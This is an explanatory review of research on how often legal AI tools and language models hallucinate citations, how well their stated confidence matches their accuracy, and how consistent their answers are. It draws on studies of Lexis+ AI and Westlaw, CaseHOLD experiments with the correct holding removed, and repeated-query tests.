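Errors can enter at every step, starting with the search. A similarity search finds documents that resemble the question, but these don't always answer it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge, which other courts had almost never cited. They suspect that the search matched on the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and on the word "judge", which occurs nine times in an order of about 900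 words. When they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term.

Sometimes a search can't succeed without legal analysis. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash. A lawyer would recognise that the question is about negligence and look for negligence cases. Ask Practical Law AI instead retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

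When the search misses the right authority, the model still has to write something, and language models are poor at recognizing that the authority is missing. In Demir's experiments with CaseHOLD, six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the questions from which he had removed the right one, although they could have answered "none of these". The three products use other models, but those models are in the same position whenever the search fails.

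Even a relevant document may no longer be good law. Law libraries keep overruled opinions, and the text of those opinions doesn't show that they were overruled. The Supreme Court abandoned the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022. Lexis+ AI still applied the standard, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real and still valid case that describes *Casey*. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, even though the three articles it cited all discuss the reversal, one of them in its title.

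That last example is partly a failure of reading, which can happen even when the search has worked. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a bank recovers part of its money when it takes the collateral on a fraudulent loan. The Supreme Court held the opposite. The tool also wrote that a federal court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement. In another answer, it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

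In an opinion, a judge sets out the losing side's arguments and the lower court's reasoning in the same prose as the court's own view, often for pages. A model can take a sentence from those arguments or that reasoning and mistakenly present it as the law.

### Grading an answer and its source

Dahl and colleagues defined hallucination as a conflict with the legal record. This definition misses true statements with the wrong source attached, an error that matters a good deal for a research tool. Magesh and colleagues therefore graded each response on correctness and, if it was correct, on whether its citations supported it. They illustrate the scheme with the question whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

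| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No, there is no such right | Hallucinated |

The scheme can count a response as correct even if it only partly answers the question. But it counts the whole response as a hallucination if the response contains a single false statement or relies on an overruled case, even though a lawyer might have found that case a useful starting point.

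The vendors used "hallucination" to mean different things. LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were free of hallucination, which is true if it means only that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would pass that test. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible response that was completely false. A buyer comparing the two companies' claims could not have known which errors either company had ruled out.

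Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to be hard. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as a point on which the federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers publicly registered all but one of the questions before running them, so that they couldn't choose ones they already knew the tools would fail. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, so they pasted in each question by hand.

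One of three graders marked each response by hand. A fourth grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded a sample of 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% (Cohen's kappa of 0.77). So perhaps one grade in seven is disputable, which could move a tool's rates by a few points in either direction.

### What the three tools got wrong

The last column of this table is calculated from the others and gives the share of answers, excluding incomplete responses, that contained a hallucination.

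| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error on each hallucination rate is five to seven percentage points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is unlikely to be due to chance. Hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions about a particular jurisdiction or date than for general ones.

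Part of the gap arises because Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more statements that can be false. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, and the errors were independent, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained at least one error. The actual figure was 44%, so length explains less than half of the difference. Longer answers also take more time to check.

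Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages it gave to the model. They used the lists of documents to infer the likely causes of each error. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated responses to which each cause contributed. Many responses had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
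| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (overruled, wrong court or place) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These shares are based on only about 35 hallucinated responses each for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI and about 67 for Westlaw, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The contrast between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is large enough to take seriously. Most of Lexis+ AI's errors came from failing to find the right law, while most of Westlaw's came from misreading it. A better search engine would help with the first problem but do little for the second, because the model often already had the relevant case.

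The false-premise results in the bottom row are good news, since older chatbots readily described dissents that didn't exist. When Magesh and colleagues asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases to support this. GPT-4 also handled the false premises well in this test, so the improvement can't all be due to retrieval.

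These figures don't estimate how often a lawyer using the tools for ordinary work would meet an error. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, and Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions because those are the ones that call for research. They were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a rate of 17% on such questions is enough to show that it had not.

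### The argument over which product was tested

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The tool draws on guidance articles written by the company's lawyers and has no direct access to cases or statutes, so many of the questions fell outside its library. A poor score on those questions is weak evidence about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches the full collection of case law.

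Magesh and colleagues reply that Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research during their first evaluation, when the company sold that tool only to law firms. They add that the company markets the Practical Law collection for general legal research, and that several law schools describe Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product.

Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research after the first results came out. They ran the same questions on it between 23 and 27 May 2024 and published a revised version on 3 June with separate figures for AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often and had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

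When LexisNexis released the second generation of its tool, it stayed with a narrower claim than its earlier one, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promise excludes most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues recorded for Lexis+ AI, in which the link worked but the linked case didn't support the answer. The 2024 figures do not cover the new version.

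### Refusals, links and red flags

A research tool could show a lawyer how far to trust its answers in several ways, the simplest of which is declining to answer. Casetext, a company that Thomson Reuters bought, advertised that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, would answer from reliable sources or not answer at all. If a tool declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong, its refusals would be a useful confidence signal, and its remaining answers would be safer to rely on.

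Ask Practical Law AI offers the closest test of whether tools that leave more questions unanswered are more reliable when they answer, and the result is discouraging. Its responses were incomplete 62% of the time, yet almost half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, which answered far more of the questions. The most likely reason is that the tool failed to answer when the company's lawyers had written nothing on a topic, but answered when they had written something related, whether or not it had interpreted the article correctly.

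This comparison is rough because the two products differ in more than their willingness to answer. A proper test would force each tool to answer the questions it had refused and check whether those answers were worse. The incomplete category also combines refusals with correct answers that lacked citations, although the two differ for the user. Magesh and colleagues slightly reworded some questions to get an answer with factual content, so in ordinary use the tools may give substantive answers slightly less often than the table suggests. GPT-4 had even less chance to show doubt because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

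Links are the other visible signal. Lawyers tend to trust a statement more when it links to a real case, and vendors that advertise their links rely on this. In the abortion example, *Reynolds* also appeared with a positive symbol from Shepard's, the LexisNexis citation service. The symbol was correct for *Reynolds*, although the answer depended on *Casey*.

Westlaw's own warning system, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. It could have caught many of the superseded authorities, but Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw AI-Assisted Research state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer, about when a court of equity may also decide legal issues, included an exception with no citation. The exception's wording appeared in a search result listed below the answer, a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled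 on that issue.

Magesh and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm from outside, that the software writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a red flag. If they are right, a filter meant to keep bad cases away from lawyers removed the warning but left the bad law in the answer. An uncited sentence in an otherwise well-cited answer would then have deserved the most suspicion, though few users would have known this.

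Refusals and links don't give the user a numerical confidence score. Magesh and colleagues describe displays that contain an answer, its citations and a list of the documents retrieved. They recorded no confidence scores, so their study can't show whether any of the three products was calibrated. It does provide graded answers, which are also needed to measure calibration. If a vendor attached a confidence score to each response, anyone with access could compare the scores with the grades and calculate the expected calibration error and the AUROC.

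A confidence score would have to vary with the answer and measure something specific. Labeling every complete Lexis+ AI answer "79% reliable" would have been calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. A score for whether the search found relevant documents could still be high for the *Robers* answer, because the search found the right case and the model misread it. A score based on the language model's token probabilities could be high for the *Casey* answer, because the model had no doubt seen the undue burden standard many times in training. Retrieval and reading can fail separately, as the table of causes shows, so a single score would need to cover both.

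In 2024 Magesh and colleagues wrote that no legal AI company had yet given lawyers specific information about the risks of its own tool. Most American states have adopted professional rules that require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the help they use, and the California and New York bars have advised them to understand the risks of AI tools. Without error rates or scores, a lawyer must either check every statement, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, or guess which ones to check. Demir wants anyone who evaluates such tools to publish not only their accuracy but also how often they cite a case when none fits and how often they cite nothing when a case does fit. He leaves it to the lawyer or firm to choose between a tool that cites more readily and one that cites more cautiously.

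### *Mercante v. Tarzia*

Courts have so far held lawyers responsible for checking the output of whichever tool they use. On 2 October 2026, Judge Margo Brodie of the federal court in Brooklyn ruled on a lawyer's use of AI in a defamation case between a video-game journalist and an online content creator. According to Demir, the author of the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

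*When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's account of the ruling, focuses on the worst error. The defendant's lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173", on a point about fee motions. The plaintiff noticed signs of AI use in several filings, and the lawyer withdrew the citation when challenged.

Neither Greenberg Traurig nor Demir says that Westlaw's tool invented a case. Greenberg Traurig doesn't name the tool, and Demir mentions only the unchecked propositions. The "WL" in the citation doesn't show that the case came from Westlaw. Westlaw assigns those numbers to the decisions in its database, but any chatbot trained on enough American briefs can write one that looks right. Legal-research products more typically attach an unsupported proposition to a real case than invent a case. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counts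 in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Judge Brodie found that the lawyer had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal basis. She interpreted the rule as requiring lawyers to read the authorities they cite to confirm that they exist and are valid. The lawyer's admission that he had used AI without checking the results counted against him.

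He still escaped a penalty. A magistrate judge had chosen to warn him that any further false citations would bring sanctions, and Judge Brodie only had to decide whether that choice was clearly wrong. She decided it wasn't, but added that she was not approving what he had done and that the magistrate judge could well have punished him.

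## How reliable is a current model's confidence when a legal question has a known answer?

Research products sold to lawyers give links and refusals instead of confidence scores, so evidence about the scores has to come from testing language models directly. The cleanest tests use questions with an answer key, but few of them concern law. The most informative legal test, which Demir published in October 2026, covers a single multiple-choice task. Two broader studies from the same year help interpret it.

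### Confidence lags behind difficulty

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model how likely its answers were to be right. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended on how hard the questions were. On reading questions from an American college entrance exam, o3 was right 98% of the time and stated 76% confidence. On logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence.

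Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. It is underconfident by 5 percentage points on the easy test and overconfident by 25 on the hard one.

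Difficulty is hard to measure, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which they could calculate it. They gave models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chance from American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, when the real chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the real chance was 92.0%.

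Five of the models are marketed as reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Memorization may explain part of the difference, because three of the five showed strong signs of reciting the life tables in at least half of their answers.

None of the six sets has questions about law. Even the law school puzzles ask things like which student gives a report on which day. But the puzzles do show that a question's difficulty depends on the model. Four of the 11 models solved about 96% of them, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved about 37% of the same puzzles, with an average confidence of 78%. A lawyer can't tell from the question which group her model belongs to. If the pattern carries over to law, confidence will be most inflated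 where models are weakest, which for the models that Dahl and colleagues tested was on questions about trial court cases.

### Reasoning models on legal questions

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 worked answers from six downloadable reasoning models with between 4 and 33 billion parameters, and compared more than ten ways of scoring how likely each answer was to be right. Of the 51,951 test questions, 21,167 came from LegalBench, a suite of legal reasoning tasks, and the rest covered medicine, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

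Most of the methods train a small separate program on graded examples to predict whether the final answer is right, using the text of the reasoning or the model's internal activations. The simplest method asks the model to pick one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". That method had the worst calibration, with an average ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. A program that read the whole text of the reasoning had the best AUROC, 0.672, and a version that also used the separate steps had the best ECE, 0.148, but even these figures are not good.

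The legal results are worse for Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, the smallest of the six models. On LegalBench, every method's AUROC for this model fell between 0.49 and 0.56, so the confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.497, about the same as chance. On a set of general reasoning puzzles, the best method reached 0.76 for the same model.

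Some methods nevertheless reached a low ECE of about 0.02 on the legal questions, but the model answered only about half of those questions correctly, so a method can reach that ECE by scoring nearly every answer close to 0.5.

Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning is a small model, so its results are weak evidence about larger ones. The problem also appears outside law. On medical exam questions, most of the trained methods were close to chance when Khanmohammadi and colleagues averaged over all six models.

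### Removing the right answer

A lawyer's search often finds no authority that fits, and a useful tool should report this. Demir tested whether models do so by removing the correct answers from CaseHOLD.

American judges often follow a citation with a few words in brackets on what the cited case decided, such as "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store". CaseHOLD blanks out those words and makes them the correct option. It takes the four wrong options from citations to other cases, choosing ones with similar wording.

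Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 questions in the test set, stating that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 questions picked at random, he replaced the true holding with the most similarly worded holding from elsewhere in the test, using a similarity cap to exclude near-duplicates, so "none" became the correct answer. The replacements resembled the deleted holdings about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options do (average similarity of 0.28 against 0.30), so they should not stand out. In the other 3,644 questions, the true holding stayed and "none" was wrong.

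Six of the ten models he tested generate text, and most of those are among their makers' cheaper models. They received the passage as a chat message and replied with the letter of one option. The other four are decision models.

Decision models are built on language models but return probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev. Commentators also call these models "System One", after Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. One open method uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the letters of the answer options, then adds light training. TypeSafe trains Jev by rewarding probabilities that match outcomes, whereas chatbot makers usually train on which answers people prefer. Jev's exact architecture and training are secret.

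| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| *Text-generating models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
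| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on the original test poorly predicts its result in the third column. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Mistral Small on the original test but was far more likely to pick a holding when none was right. pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the original test but differed by almost 19 points on the harder one.

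Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected about one in four questions that had a right answer, so part of its advantage comes from its tendency to answer "none". The AUROC of the probability for "none", which does not depend on that tendency, was 0.784 for Jev and 0.887 for pplx-decider. pplx-decider's probabilities therefore better separated questions with a right answer from those without one, but it was less cautious about picking a holding.

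A decision model returns probabilities, so the user can choose how high the probability of "none" must be before the tool declines to cite. At the default threshold, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions with no right answer. Lowering the threshold raised this to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answerable questions it wrongly rejected from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini, the best text-generating model, recognised 62.2% while also wrongly rejecting 4.2%. However, Gemini cost about 55 times as much per question, and it gives the user no threshold to adjust when it is asked only for a letter.

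Since the strongest models can often pick a holding from the citation alone, Demir also checked how much they relied on recall. He replaced every case name and citation in 406 passages with invented ones. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models mostly worked from the passage.

### What a stated 91% was worth

In a pilot on 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The main experiment did not collect confidence scores from the text-generating models. On pilot questions with no correct holding, GPT-6 Luna still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error over the pilot was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

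A lawyer who took a confidence of 0.91 at face value would expect about one error in eleven, but all of those picks were wrong. The pilot's result fits the hard-easy effect, since recognising that an answer is missing is harder for these models than choosing among answers.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence was far too high on average, but it was still somewhat informative. When Demir treated any answer with confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, the model's wrong picks fell to about the level he got by letting a decision model veto its answers, so a fair share of them must have scored below that cut-off. However, finding the right cut-off takes a set of questions with known answers, and a user who guessed 0.80 might have caught far fewer wrong picks. Demir does not say how many right answers the cut-off discarded.

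Coarse confidence scores also limit how finely the cut-off can be set. In tests by Michael and colleagues on ages at death, 91% of the confidence scores from models not marketed as reasoning models were multiples of five. If most of a model's scores are 85, 90 or 95, moving the cut-off by one point can reclassify many answers or none.

### Asking a second model

Demir also tried using the two kinds of model together. The simplest rule is an agreement gate, which accepts a text-generating model's answer only if a decision model picks the same option and otherwise sends the question to a person. He scored the gate on 3,720 questions, pairing Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider. A wrong citation is any wrong holding that the gate accepts. An unnecessary review is a question that the gate sends to a person although the right holding was on the list.

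| Per 100 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Total cost if a wrong citation costs the same as a review | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Total cost if a wrong citation costs five times as much | 95.0 | 59.7 |

The gate halves the wrong citations and quadruples the unnecessary reviews. The last row counts each wrong citation as five unnecessary reviews, so the total is 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 = 95.0 for Gemini alone and 5 × 9.4 + 12.7 = 59.7 with the gate. The gate does better whenever a wrong citation is more than about 1.08 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no measured value for this ratio, and his multiples are only illustrations. But a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and an unnecessary review takes only the time of a lookup, so almost any lawyer would put the ratio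 well above 1.08.

The 12.7 figure understates how much work people still have to do when the gate is used. Demir counts a question as correct if no listed holding was right and the system declined to cite one. That is a fair measure of the system, but someone still has to find the authority. If about 31% of these 3,720 questions lacked a right holding, as in the full set, Gemini alone leaves about 23 questions in 100 without a citation, and Gemini with the gate leaves between 35 and 44.

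On the same assumption, the gate reduces the share of cited holdings that are wrong by less than half, from about one in four when Gemini works alone to about one in six or seven. The remaining errors are ones on which both models agreed. All of these rates depend on the 31% that Demir chose, and a lawyer whose searches usually succeed would see fewer wrong citations under either system.

The gate works because the two models tend to fail on different questions, and it doesn't need an expensive model. GLM 5.3 Flash gated by pplx-decider made wrong citations on 12.8% of questions, fewer than Gemini alone, at about one-ninth of the cost.

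### Copying calibration into a local model

Many law firms can't send client documents to an outside company, so they can't use most of these models for much of their work. Demir tried to transfer Jev's calibration to Qwen3-8B, which a firm can run on its own hardware, using distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions, without giving it the correct answers, until its probabilities for the six options came close to Jev's. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

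| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when a holding was right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev itself, for comparison | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

The ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, below the teacher's. Training on an answer key gave almost the same ECE but made the model 11 points more accurate. A firm without labelled data could therefore get the calibration at little cost, but its model would also make Jev's mistakes, including rejecting one in four answerable questions.

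Demir trained each version once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. He trained and tested Qwen3-8B on the same kind of question, with "none" as an option and the correct holding sometimes missing. The student model's 0.025 may therefore not hold for a firm that asks about statutes, or whose searches miss the correct holding more or less often than it was missing in the test.

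### Does accuracy scoring teach models to guess?

Demir cites a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues to explain why models pick a holding when they could decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that to write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and that models make mistakes at this task. They argue that these mistakes persist because training and benchmarks reward guessing.

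Guessing always pays on most benchmarks because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". If a test instead gives one mark for a right answer and takes off $c$ marks for a wrong one, guessing with a chance $p$ of being right pays only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of four marks, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

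Demir's results show that accuracy favours the bolder model, pplx-decider. On the version of the test with missing holdings, it was right on 73.1% of questions and Jev on 63.9%. But pplx-decider made about 26 wrong citations per 100 questions and Jev about 18. If a wrong citation is weighted five times as heavily as an unnecessary review, the total penalty per 100 questions is about 130 for pplx-decider and 109 for Jev, so Jev ranks higher.

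The evidence that this kind of scoring caused the models' behaviour is weaker. Demir suggests that text-generating models guess because developers grade them on answering, while decision models are more careful because developers train them on outcomes. Jev fits this explanation, but GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked a wrong holding about as often as GLM 5.3 Flash and much more often than Gemini. Qwen3-8B does not fit either. It is a text-generating model, but before its training on CaseHOLD it answered "none" to most questions, whether or not one of the holdings was right.

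Qwen3-8B's results also give a rough idea of how much of the problem would remain without the incentive to pick a holding. The version trained on correct answers saw "none" marked as right whenever it was right, so declining earned full credit. It still picked a holding in 38.1% of the questions where "none" was right, almost exactly Gemini's rate. Better scoring would not fix these errors. Some passages don't contain enough to show that a plausible holding is wrong, or the model can't use what they contain. Testing the incentive properly would require training one model under two marking schemes and comparing the results, which Demir did not set out to do.

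The study is a preprint by a single author, though he has released the code, the data and every model's outputs for others to check. It covers one task, in English, on United States case law, with one prompt for each kind of model. The text-generating models ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none, and more reasoning might improve or worsen their results. The experiment also does not cover other ways an authority can be missing, such as when a later court has overruled the case or the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

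### Checking a claim against the opinion itself

CaseHOLD shows the model the passage that cites a case but not the case itself. A lawyer checking a citation would read the opinion to see whether it supports the claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on this task. It gave each model the full text of a recent decision of New York's highest court and one short claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

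The test has 3,396 claims, which a language model wrote in the style of real appeal briefs. About a quarter match the decision. Half contradict it, for example by turning "affirmed" into "reversed" or by attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. The last quarter add something plausible that the decision never mentions, such as a precedent or an argument.

The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 81% correctly. Across the seven models, 4.3% of the contradicted claims were labelled as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Llama 3.3 70B labelled almost half of the unaddressed claims as supported. Missing support is therefore harder for the models to notice than contradiction, even with the whole opinion in the prompt. Uncited precedents were the hardest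 to catch, with an average accuracy of 72%.

Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Most models labelled the claim as supported, and the benchmark marks them wrong because those words are not in the decision. That is right for a test of whether a model sticks to the text, but few judges would object to the citation.

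Real briefs contain a much smaller share of bad claims than this test, so a citation that passes the checker is more likely to be sound. If five of 100 citations claimed something the opinion does not address, a checker with the seven models' average rates would flag about four of the five and raise about two false alarms. Of the roughly 94 citations it passed, about one would be bad. The checkers in the study by Liu and colleagues did worse, but they had to find the opinions first.

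Demir and Canbaz recorded the models' labels without any confidence scores, so the test can't show whether a model was less sure about the claims it got wrong. The results do support asking a second model, because only eight of the 3,396 claims were mislabeled by all seven models, though 290 were mislabeled by at least three.

### Contracts

ContractNLI, an older contract-review test, has the same three-way structure, asking whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Jev and nine language models on this test several times. They kept the contract and the target statement fixed but changed other parts of the request, such as which other statements the model could see and the order in which it had to answer.

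They found that a model's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions change. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 statements correctly. On a second run with different neighbouring statements, it corrects six of its errors but mislabels six statements that it had labelled correctly. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it has changed its answer on at least 12 statements. A firm that compared only the scores would see no difference, even if one of the new errors concerned a clause in a contract its client was about to sign. Answers that stay the same across runs can also be wrong.

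Jev was the cheapest and fastest in the baseline test, but the language models that companies host online were more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also found that models made different kinds of errors, which the overall rankings hide. These differences matter to lawyers. A model that treats a contract's silence as permission could let a client sign without a protection she thinks she has, while a model that wrongly flags contradictions would only waste time.

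## Does a model give the same answer when a legal question is repeated or reworded?

The contract-review models changed some of their answers when other parts of the request changed. Many models also give different answers to an identical request. A lawyer may ask on Monday whether her client should win and get a yes, then send the same words on Tuesday and get a no. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single answer, but she can use how often the answer changes as a rough measure of confidence.

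### What repeated answers measure

A chatbot normally picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, so the same question can lead to different arguments and conclusions. Over many runs, the share of answers that conclude "the tenant wins" approaches the model's total probability of reaching that conclusion by any line of reasoning. This share measures how strongly the model leans towards an answer, not whether the answer is right.

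In a US federal civil case, a party normally has 30 days to appeal, or 60 days if the federal government is involved as a party. Suppose a woman who has lost a suit against a federal agency asks a model for her deadline ten times. It answers "30 days" seven times, because that is the usual rule, and "60 days" three times. Seven of the ten answers agree on "30 days", but the chance that it is right is zero.

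When a model gives the same answer to a legal question in seven of ten runs, you need an answer key to estimate the chance that it is right. If the more frequent answer is right on 18 of 40 questions that split seven to three, that chance is 45%. For another model it might be 85%.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case from genetics, in which three language models were asked to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. The models returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some of their lists had no genes in common with the list from standard statistical software.

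### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Commercial models often give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero. At that setting the model always takes the most probable token, so the text should be the same every time.

One likely reason a model answers the same question differently is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model's scores are sums of many numbers, and the processors may not add them in the same order each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) lists this among the possible causes. Cloud services may also send identical requests to different hardware, or divide the work differently as traffic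 changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can't confirm any of these causes because the companies keep their systems closed.

Such tiny differences matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. But a legal analysis runs to hundreds of tokens, and one different word early on can change everything after it.

Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence of confidence at temperature zero than at a normal temperature. A model that favours the landlord in 70% of its answers at a normal temperature might do so every time at temperature zero.

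### Five hundred hard cases, twenty times each

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wanted hard questions, so they built 500 from federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names to make the models less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three leading models of late 2024 which party should prevail, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. They called a question unstable for a model if its 20 answers were not all the same.

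| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

More runs would have found more instability. If a model reverses itself once in 50 runs on average, a set of 20 will show no reversal about two-thirds of the time. On the other hand, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly all 20 runs on many of their unstable questions.

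The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on only 14 of them (28%, with a margin of 12 points), although its temperature is fixed at 1, which one would expect to make it vary more.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a lawyer who read only one answer would have seen nothing wrong with it. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one free-speech case about commercial activity, the model's answers upheld a restriction only when they concluded that it went no further than necessary.

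The unstable questions mostly differed from model to model. Only 24 of the 500 were unstable for all three, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. The judges had disagreed on all 500, so the test doesn't measure how stable the models are on easy questions.

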